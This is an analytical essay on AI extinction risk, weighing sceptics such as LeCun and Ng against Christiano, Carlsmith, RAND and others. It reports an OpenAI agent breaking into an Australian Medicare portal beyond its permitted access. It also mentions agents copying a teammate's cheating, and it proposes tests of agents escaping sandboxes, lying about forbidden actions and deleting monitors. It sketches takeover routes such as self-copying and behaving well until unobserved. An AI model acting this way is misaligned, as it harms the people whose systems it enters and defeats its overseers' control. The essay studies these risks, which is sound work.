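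Some experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. One would give agents a task they can finish inside a fully sealed sandbox and count how often they try to get out. If LeCun is right that they only do as they are told, the number should be close to zero, and it should be zero when the instructions forbid leaving. Another would ask agents what they had done and compare how often they give false answers about forbidden actions and about permitted ones. A model that is merely unreliable should get both wrong about equally often.

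The October case of the missing monitor suggests a third test. An agent would get 1,000 jobs in which it has to move a program and match a reference version that lacks one component. In half of the jobs the missing component is a monitor that watches the agent, and in the other half it is a harmless counter of page visits. Suppose the agent deletes the counter in 40 of its 500 jobs. If it also deletes the monitor in about 40, it is copying the reference too literally, as LeCun would expect. If it deletes the monitor in 80, something about being monitored affects what it does, because chance would hardly ever produce so large a gap. If it deletes the monitor in only 5, it is taking extra care to keep the oversight in place. The researchers would have to decide in advance how big a gap counts, and repeat the test with an explicit instruction to keep the monitor.

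ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models have a propensity to evade monitoring of this kind.

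## The argument that safety will be engineered step by step

LeCun's argument can hold even if today's agents misbehave. He thinks that faults are normal in a new technology and that engineers fix them as they go, so a sandbox that fails to contain an agent is a reason to build a better one. As in his earlier arguments, he concludes that the fear is mistaken. But this argument relies on predictions about how fast AI will progress and how companies will behave, which could turn out to be wrong.

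### Jets, standards and an off switch

In 2023 LeCun told TIME that people who expect a superintelligent system to escape as soon as it is turned on are imagining an absurd kind of engineering. He compared it to a company in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests, and putting a thousand people on board in the hope that it would not blow up. Airliners became safe, he said, through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He had already accepted in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that there would be mistakes, as when early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

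LeCun also told the BBC in 2023 that even a very advanced AI would run in a data centre "with an off switch". Mogg's *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes his next sentence, "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards. He added that AI evolves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

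Together these remarks make an argument with three premises:

1. AI improves slowly enough for engineers to correct one generation of systems before a much more powerful one arrives.
2. Faults first cause failures that people survive and notice.
3. Developers stop, or hold a system back, when they learn that it is unsafe.

If all three are true, a system with a serious fault should never become powerful enough to kill everyone, but if any is false, the comparison with aircraft is much less reassuring.

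### How far aviation met the conditions

TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's remarks, pointing out that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. This doesn't refute him, because a crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but everyone else can still examine the wreckage and repair other aircraft of the same type. For society as a whole, aviation almost perfectly met the condition that failures be survivable.

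Aviation engineers did less well at noticing faults in time. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. De Havilland had tested the cabin for metal fatigue, but on a section it had already put under very high pressure. This had strengthened the metal, so the section lasted far longer than the cabins in service would. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers fixed everything they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Just over two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split.

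The airline stopped when warned, but it started again before anyone knew the cause. The US aviation regulator did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX soon enough. After the first crash, in October 2018, it estimated that the type might crash about 15 more times over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346.

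Flying nevertheless became extraordinarily safe, in large part because of certification and accident investigation. Before a design can carry passengers, the manufacturer must show a public authority that it meets written requirements. After an accident, investigators who did not build the aircraft examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish the cause. Regulators can then order every operator of that type to make the same repair. Engineers' skill was necessary, but the system also relied on outsiders who could refuse a certificate or uncover what a company would rather not publish. LeCun's condition about "proper safety standards" therefore covers most of what made aviation safe.

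### Eighty-three days in Australia

An incident involving an AI agent in June 2026 tested these conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

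OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to a public tip-off address, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

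The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Australian hack the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better".

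LeCun could fairly cite much of this as support for his argument, because it is roughly how aviation learned from accidents. The failure was small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. People learned of the failure, and it led to a government taskforce, money from OpenAI for cyber defences and more support for an AI safety law in 2027.

But although OpenAI could presumably have switched the agent off at any moment, it had no reason to, because nobody knew what the agent was doing. People notice an airliner crash because the plane doesn't arrive, whereas an agent that breaks into a server and then completes its task looks like a success until someone reads the logs. OpenAI had billions of runs to check. It also built the agent, looked for the fault and chose when to tell the people affected, work that aviation divides among a manufacturer,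 an investigator and a regulator.

### Would developers see the danger and stop?

LeCun expressed his trust in developers most plainly on Twitter in 2023, during a series of arguments, including one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

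He repeated to Yudkowsky his 2019 argument that laws already control superhuman entities such as companies. Yudkowsky replied that combining people does little to improve their thinking. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov beat a huge team of chess players who had expert advisers. If a company is not much cleverer than its best employee, centuries of corporate law have not given anyone practice at controlling a superintelligence. One reader objected that most work is less like chess than like an army, where each extra person adds strength. That is true of building cars or software, but finding a loophole that nobody has thought of is more like chess.

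Another commenter drew a more useful distinction between "there is no threat" and "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". Someone who believes the second should want good ways of measuring the danger and institutions able to slow development. The commenter thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. LeCun had called a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable almost at once, "utterly impossible". The commenter agreed that the fastest versions were very unlikely, but put the probability of a takeoff lasting months above 10%.

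Companies have reasons to release unsafe products and keep them running. Such products can be very profitable, and a company that holds one back may expect a competitor to release its own. In the 2019 thread, Russell said of Facebook's recommendation system that "we cannot switch it off", because it belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit.

LeCun's position in 2026 makes this premise harder to defend. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that AI might become uncontrollable, and people in the industry were discussing a slowdown. In Seoul, LeCun argued against a slowdown. He can consistently say that those warnings are wrong and that a real danger would look different, but then developers need to agree on what a real danger looks like. LeCun's own test, whether a machine can rival a cat, would not have led OpenAI to check on an agent that was reading about medical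 spending.

### A gradualist changes his forecast

Paul Christiano is an awkward critic for LeCun because he shared much of this outlook. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. On 9 September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

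His reasoning attacks the premise about slow progress:

1. AI may soon be able to do all of the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements.
3. This feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain.
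4. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models.

The last step would mean progress more than 18 times as fast as the recent average. At that rate, the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email would contain about four years of progress. By the time OpenAI told a victim about a fault in one generation of agents, several newer generations might already exist. Gradualists can reply that AI would also speed up the search for faults. But it would have to speed up the rest of the process too, including OpenAI's decision to notify the agency and the agency's reading of the email.

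Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. These are estimates of loss of control, not extinction, though he thinks "most people could die" afterward.

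He also doubts that developers would notice trouble and stop. He told Patel that the companies' methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to show when things are going wrong. Even if they were, slowing down would be painful because the companies' security is weak. Someone might steal a dangerous system that a developer held back, and an off switch in one data centre can't turn off a copy in another. Christiano wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms until they can protect what they have. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). One chapter of the interview is titled "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it", which resembles the untested jet that LeCun thought nobody would be stupid enough to fly.

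One expert's change of mind is not strong evidence, and Christiano himself estimates that a year without a takeover is much more likely than a year with one. But his change of mind is stronger evidence than a similar warning from Yudkowsky, because Christiano initially believed in gradual progress and gave specific reasons for doubting it.

### Machines that guard against machines

LeCun also had a fallback in 2019 in case a faulty system does get out. He said that a specialised guardian machine with similar computing resources "will win every time".

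Specialized systems beat general ones when both do the same task. A chess program on a laptop beats a chatbot that needs a data centre. But a rogue system could avoid the tasks its guardian was best at. It could copy itself elsewhere, persuade an employee to help, or behave well until nobody was looking, and a guardian able to counter all of that would itself have to be fairly general. Equal computing power also doesn't guarantee equal ability. If algorithms improve as quickly as Christiano fears, a guardian from last year could lose to a newer system running on the same chips. LeCun's claim is plausible for narrow threats that engineers know in advance, such as a particular way of breaking into a server, but much less so for the cases that worry Russell.

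Ng made a more modest, testable claim in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he gave the Senate in 2023. Responding to the fear that AI would become very good at finding security flaws in software, he argued that "if vulnerabilities get exposed more easily, the advantage lies with the defender", because defenders can repair what they find. He cited open-source software, which is often very secure because anyone can inspect its code. He made an exception for unequal opponents, such as a state with advanced AI attacking a regional bank.

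A defender can remain vulnerable even when its AI is as capable as the attacker's. In a program with 100 flaws, for example, each side's AI might find 90. If both find the same 90 and the defender repairs them first, the attacker has none to exploit. If their searches are independent, the attacker will on average find 9 of the 10 flaws that the defender missed, and may need only one. Ng's claim is therefore strongest when both sides use similar tools and the defender acts quickly.

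AI has made security flaws easier to find. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November 2026. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI. But according to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, part of the growth in recent years is because more organisations can now add entries to the CVE catalogue.

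Ng's argument depends on people repairing flaws, but a count of published flaws does not show how many they have repaired. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize flaws by which ones attackers use, which systems are exposed and what damage an attack could do. Teams would not need this advice if they could repair every flaw promptly.

According to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so when the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. The US government's much shorter list of exploited flaws grew less. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%. The Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the two counts grow for different reasons.

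Defenders seem to have gained more than attackers so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But defenders have little time. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports the security company Rapid7's finding that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure. Publishing a flaw also alerts attackers to it, so an organisation that takes a month to install a repair may be worse off because the flaw was found.

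Ng's claim seems right for organisations that can repair their software within days, but his exception seems to cover many others. The Medicare portal belonged to a national government, and an agent found its flaw before the government did.

### Fast capabilities, slow institutions

The best recent version of the gradualist case drops several of LeCun's assumptions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. Two of them made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the habit of treating it as a separate species.

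Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so cures will not arrive as quickly as discoveries. They want some of these bottlenecks removed, and would like to know, for instance, what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. But they value institutions as a source of stability, and they accept that slowing change can give people valuable time.

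They also do not rely on every developer to stop when warned. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected of them. Their approach resembles how aviation became safe more than LeCun's off switch does. Airliners have spare engines, and pilots train for failures that engineers have tried to prevent.

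The argument is strongest where AI can only have an effect through institutions. A hospital, for example, can refuse to use an untested drug. But an agent that breaks the rules can act without anyone's approval. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a product, and OpenAI was still training and evaluating its models, so slow adoption could not have prevented the breach. Christiano's scenario also takes place mostly inside the companies, before hospitals, banks or governments have decided whether to adopt anything. Resilience would help people recover from a limited disaster, but it would help far less if they had permanently lost control.

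Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun to test it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and they argue that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research measure only performance on the easily checked tasks. In their first experiments, they asked leading agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. That is evidence against full automation in the next few months, though Christiano allows that full automation could take years. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the feedback loop Christiano describes will look much more likely, and there may be little time left for fine tuning.

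## The argument that there is no plausible path to extinction

In December 2023, Ng told the Senate forum that he could see no "plausible path" from AI to human extinction. This is his central argument, and it does not depend on how fast AI improves or how well companies behave. He is arguing that the fear is unsupported rather than false. But he went further than most sceptics and tried to calculate how unlikely one such path would be.

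### One in ten million

Ng advised the senators to list the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Scientists call such a rough calculation a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Ng's example was an AI takeover that causes extinction within the next 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and, deliberately or accidentally, picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 0.1%, because today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
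2. The other leading systems fail to identify the rogue and stop it. He put this at less than 1%, because companies and universities are getting better at spotting AI risks.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons. He put this at less than 1% too, because of the safeguards around such weapons. He had noted in *Existential Risk?* that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch them on its own.

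The product, 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, is indeed 1 in 10 million. Since each number is an upper limit, so is the result.

Ng then converted this into one extinction in about a billion years. The arithmetic is right, since 10 million centuries are a billion years, but it assumes that the danger is the same in every century. If AI is most dangerous in the decades when people first build machines cleverer than themselves, the risk could be high for a while and then fall to almost nothing. We would learn very little about those decades from an average waiting time. A risk of one in a billion a year is also large enough for governments to care about. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites roughly that figure for large asteroid impacts, which governments spend large sums on assessing.

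Ng called the calculation "hypothetical" and said it was meant to illustrate the method. He acknowledged that some of its assumptions were debatable, such as that an AI that wiped out humanity would be one of the top systems. In September 2026 Constantin nevertheless reported the result as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction. That reading has some basis, since Ng labelled each step "My estimate" and added that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless. But the calculation covered only one scenario. Ng discussed AI-designed bioweapons separately and gave no number for them, though he reported that most of the biologists he had consulted thought they would still be hard to make. So even if all three of his estimates are right, 1 in 10 million is not the total chance that AI causes extinction.

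### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities in this way works only if each one takes the earlier steps as given:

P(extinction) = P(rogue) × P(others fail, given a rogue) × P(means, given a rogue that others failed to stop).

The second number is therefore the chance that other systems fail in a world where a leading AI has already turned against humanity. In that world, something has probably gone badly wrong with the way developers train AI, and the other leading systems have probably had similar training. Some may be copies of the rogue. A rogue that has fooled every other system is also probably very capable, so it has a better chance of getting weapons. Ng did not say whether his numbers were conditional. His reason for the second was society's growing ability to identify risks, which is a claim about the world in general.

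This can make a big difference. Suppose that training methods are deeply flawed in 1 out of 100 possible futures and sound in the other 99. In the flawed futures, a leading system goes rogue 10% of the time, and the other systems would miss a rogue system 50% of the time. In the sound futures, no leading system goes rogue, and the others would miss one only 0.5% of the time. Overall, the chance that a leading system goes rogue is 0.1% and the chance that the others would miss it is about 1%, as Ng estimated. But systems go rogue only in the flawed futures, so the chance of missing one should be 50%. If the third step stays at 1%, the total is 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times Ng's figure.

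His first number also looks very low given how many systems it covers. If ten developers each release one leading system a year, they will release 1,000 in a century. For the chance that any of these systems goes rogue to be 0.1%, the average chance for each must be about 1 in a million. The good behavior of chatbots in 2023 can't justify such a low estimate for the systems of 2100.

The events of 2026 are mostly relevant to the second step. OpenAI took weeks to record the Medicare breach, and most of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's successful cheating. Neither case involved an AI that was trying to hurt anyone, and an agent trying to kill people might well cause more alarm. But these events make it hard to justify being 99% sure that other systems would catch a rogue AI in time.

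Someone who accepted Ng's third number could therefore reasonably choose 10% and 50% for the first two. The last column of this table shows each result multiplied by the world's population of 8 billion.

| Estimate | A leading system goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | It gains the means | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
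| Ng, with the second step conditional on the first | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
| More pessimistic | 10% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million |

The pessimistic numbers are also guesses. But changing two guesses raised the result 5,000-fold, so the calculation can't show that the risk is tiny unless Ng has good evidence for his own guesses.

### What if the calculation is wrong?

Ord and colleagues drew attention to a problem with all very small estimates of risk. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

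P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Your own estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's. They did not consider flawed arguments rare, and they cited a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

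If you have 90% confidence in Ng's figures and give the other 10% to the pessimistic ones, the risk is 0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/2,000, or about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if Ng had written one in a trillion. Even with 99.9% confidence in his figures, the risk is about 1 in 1.7 million, six times his result.

In reply to the objection that doubt could just as well lower the estimated risk, Ord and colleagues argue that practically any alternative to an extremely low estimate is higher. Doubt lowers extremely high estimates for the same reason. A person who is 99% sure of extinction but gives 10% weight to the figure of 1 in 2,000 should lower their estimate to about 89%.

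Another objection is that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates argues this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts. His average was about 1.6%, but he preferred to stress that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Ng could similarly say that his figure in the 90/10 example is still by far the most likely to be right. That would be a good reason to find out which figure is right before spending a lot of money. But anyone who has to decide before then must also count the less likely figure, because it accounts for almost all of the expected deaths.

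### Carlsmith's six premises

More than two years before Ng asked for such calculations, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a much more detailed one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, a broader outcome than extinction, by 2070. It makes each premise's probability explicitly conditional on the earlier premises.

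In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked about the same premises in a survey of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion | 65% | 80% |
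| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build versions that do not seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
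| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for doubt at each step. He put the third premise below 50% partly because he expected tests to reveal many faults before release, and because training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fourth, he expected quite a few warnings, which people might heed. He also noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and falls far short of defeating humanity.

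In May 2022 he raised his total to over 10%, without revising the individual steps. Much of that rise could come from the first two premises. If we treat them as certain and leave the rest alone, the product goes from 5% to almost 10%. Both look much more likely to be true now than in 2021. Companies already sell agents that plan, and Alexander (2026) mentions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Treating the first two premises as certain would raise the superforecasters' product only to 0.3%, because they doubted the later premises most.

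Carlsmith's original figure is about 500,000 times Ng's. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of whether the world could contain a rogue AI, a question that gets less attention than whether one will appear. Carlsmith's first four premises roughly match Ng's first step, and they multiply to 13.5%, about 135 times Ng's 0.1%. His fifth premise roughly matches Ng's other two steps, that nobody stops the AI and that it gets the means to win. Carlsmith puts this at 40% and Ng at 0.01%, a ratio of 4,000. Part of that difference arises because Carlsmith is estimating the chance that AI takes power from people, which is easier than killing all of them, but the two evidently still disagree more about containment than about whether a rogue AI will appear.

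Breaking an estimate into many steps can make it too low. When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the overall risk directly, they put it at 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. Some researchers call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total too much. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem but answers that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen.

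Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number much too low. He preferred to ask how many things must go right for people to survive. If survival depended on five safeguards, and each had a 95% chance of holding given that the others held, the chance that all five held would be only 77%. A long list of required steps can therefore make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which outcome the steps lead to. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, by contrast, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

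One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called this "an awful lot of confidence". Ng's figure implies 99.99999% confidence about a century.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was very uncertain. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high guesses for every premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. It is therefore poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. Carlsmith does partly answer Ng's complaint, because he describes a path with named steps and gives a reason for each. But the path ends with people losing power, without an account of how they would die.

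### How would everyone die?

Gary Marcus (2026) made that gap his main objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published on 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation post. For the sake of argument, he granted that machines are trying to take over (which he doubts will happen any time soon), that they are superintelligent (which he expects eventually), and that nobody can unplug them. He argued that someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the death of every human, and wrote that he had never seen anyone from the worried camp do this "with nuance and sophistication".

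The best attempt he knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares. He praised it as a call to take AI risk seriously but found its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He added that people who issue these warnings imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how wars work. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall agreed that most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come.

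Researchers at RAND, a US think tank that helped develop nuclear strategy in the cold war, do know those fields. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer described their work in the 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

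They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Disease worried them more. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But they thought a combination of germs could come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide might, if an AI could secretly arrange their production on a huge scale.

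Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. They found extinction immensely hard to bring about but "not absurd", and thought that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

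Sceptical experts looked for a path to extinction, hoping to show that there was none, and could not rule one out. Their search is a better test of Ng's claim than his own calculation. Some of their results do support him. They agree that nuclear weapons are an unlikely means of extinction, and their fourth requirement is another obstacle, which he left out. Marcus could fairly reply that naming a means and four requirements does not fully explain how an AI would meet them all.

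### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that the RAND team asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to take it over. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

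This weakens the RAND team's conclusion, because people who have lost control can't easily isolate themselves or shut down a factory. It would also raise Ng's third number, since an AI that ruled the world could easily find the means. But the Dutch were free again five years later, because other countries had kept fighting. An AI would have to subdue every country and keep control permanently. Once it had won, it would no longer need to kill people to protect itself, so their deaths would need another explanation. One possible explanation is indifference, as when people clear the forests that orangutans live in.

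### Losing to a better chess player

The reply to RAND also criticizes the team for trying to "look inside the mind of a superintelligence" and predict what it would do. Many researchers who worry about extinction think this is impossible, so in their view Ng and Marcus are asking for something nobody should expect to have. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can be sure of losing but can't predict which move will beat them, because they would prevent it if they could.

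In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the same Senate forum as Ng's statement, Russell (2023) wrote that the danger comes from an AI's competence, not consciousness, just as a human chess player loses to a more competent program. He also sketched the beginning of a path to extinction, noting that an AI without a body can send emails, buy services in the physical world and hire people to carry out any task.

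The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed plan as proof of safety. But our confidence about chess is based on a long record of games. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1% of the points, and anyone can check this by playing. We have no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Also, no amount of skill lets a player with only a king left checkmate an opponent. The RAND team was in effect asking whether the planet's size and population put an AI in a similar position.

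In a passage that Alexander quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is also limited by its need for knowledge "attainable only by observation and experimentation". A chess program has all the rules and can play millions of practice games in private, but an AI planning to kill everyone would have to learn how real germs spread and how real governments respond, and its experiments might expose the plan. Alexander replies that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last and that AI will at some point surpass people. That is very likely true, but it doesn't establish how many experiments such a plan would need.

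The chess reply, used carelessly, makes the extinction claim harder to test, because defenders of the claim can dismiss every failed scenario by saying that a smarter mind would have found a better one. If they do that, they can't also count a workable scenario as support. If finding a workable path would raise our estimate of the risk, a hard search that finds none should lower it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a workable path exists, and that human experts would find it 30% of the time if it did. If they search and find nothing, your estimate should fall to about 7%. If they would find it 90% of the time, it should fall to about 1%. The chess comparison supports the smaller drop. It could justify no drop only if experts had no chance of finding a path, which is hard to believe after RAND's partial success.

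One reader of the reply to RAND asked for at least one concrete strategy an AI could use. The reply concedes that its scenario is "speculative" and that number crunching could do little to prove or disprove it.

### Are these numbers any use to governments?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later helped to write "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", think governments should ignore all such figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

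1. **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class, because nothing like it has ever happened.
2. **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory predicts technological progress or how people will govern it.
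3. **From the forecaster's own judgement.** This leaves only a guess, and the guesses differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is almost no reason to trust their guesses about rare events. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event and differ only in that one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling from their scores which one is better, with 95% confidence, would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks throughout a long career without anyone noticing.

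This undermines Ng's figure at least as much as Carlsmith's. Ng had no reference class and no theory, and he multiplied three guesses, each supported by a sentence or two. No track record could show that he can tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 10,000. He supported his first guess by citing Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that current AI is good at avoiding accidental harm.

They would probably defend Ng on other grounds. They hold that the burden of proof is unequal because governments use high estimates to justify restrictions on people's freedom and must be able to explain those restrictions to the public. Ng used his low estimate to argue that legislators should worry about other things, which restricts nobody. Russell places the burden on developers instead, so the dispute over the numbers is partly about who has to produce them. He thinks developers should have to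 prove to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. A guess of 1 in 10 million would not meet that standard either.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which allows people to assign probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people may do this, but they object that estimates of AI extinction risk have too little evidence behind them to guide policy.

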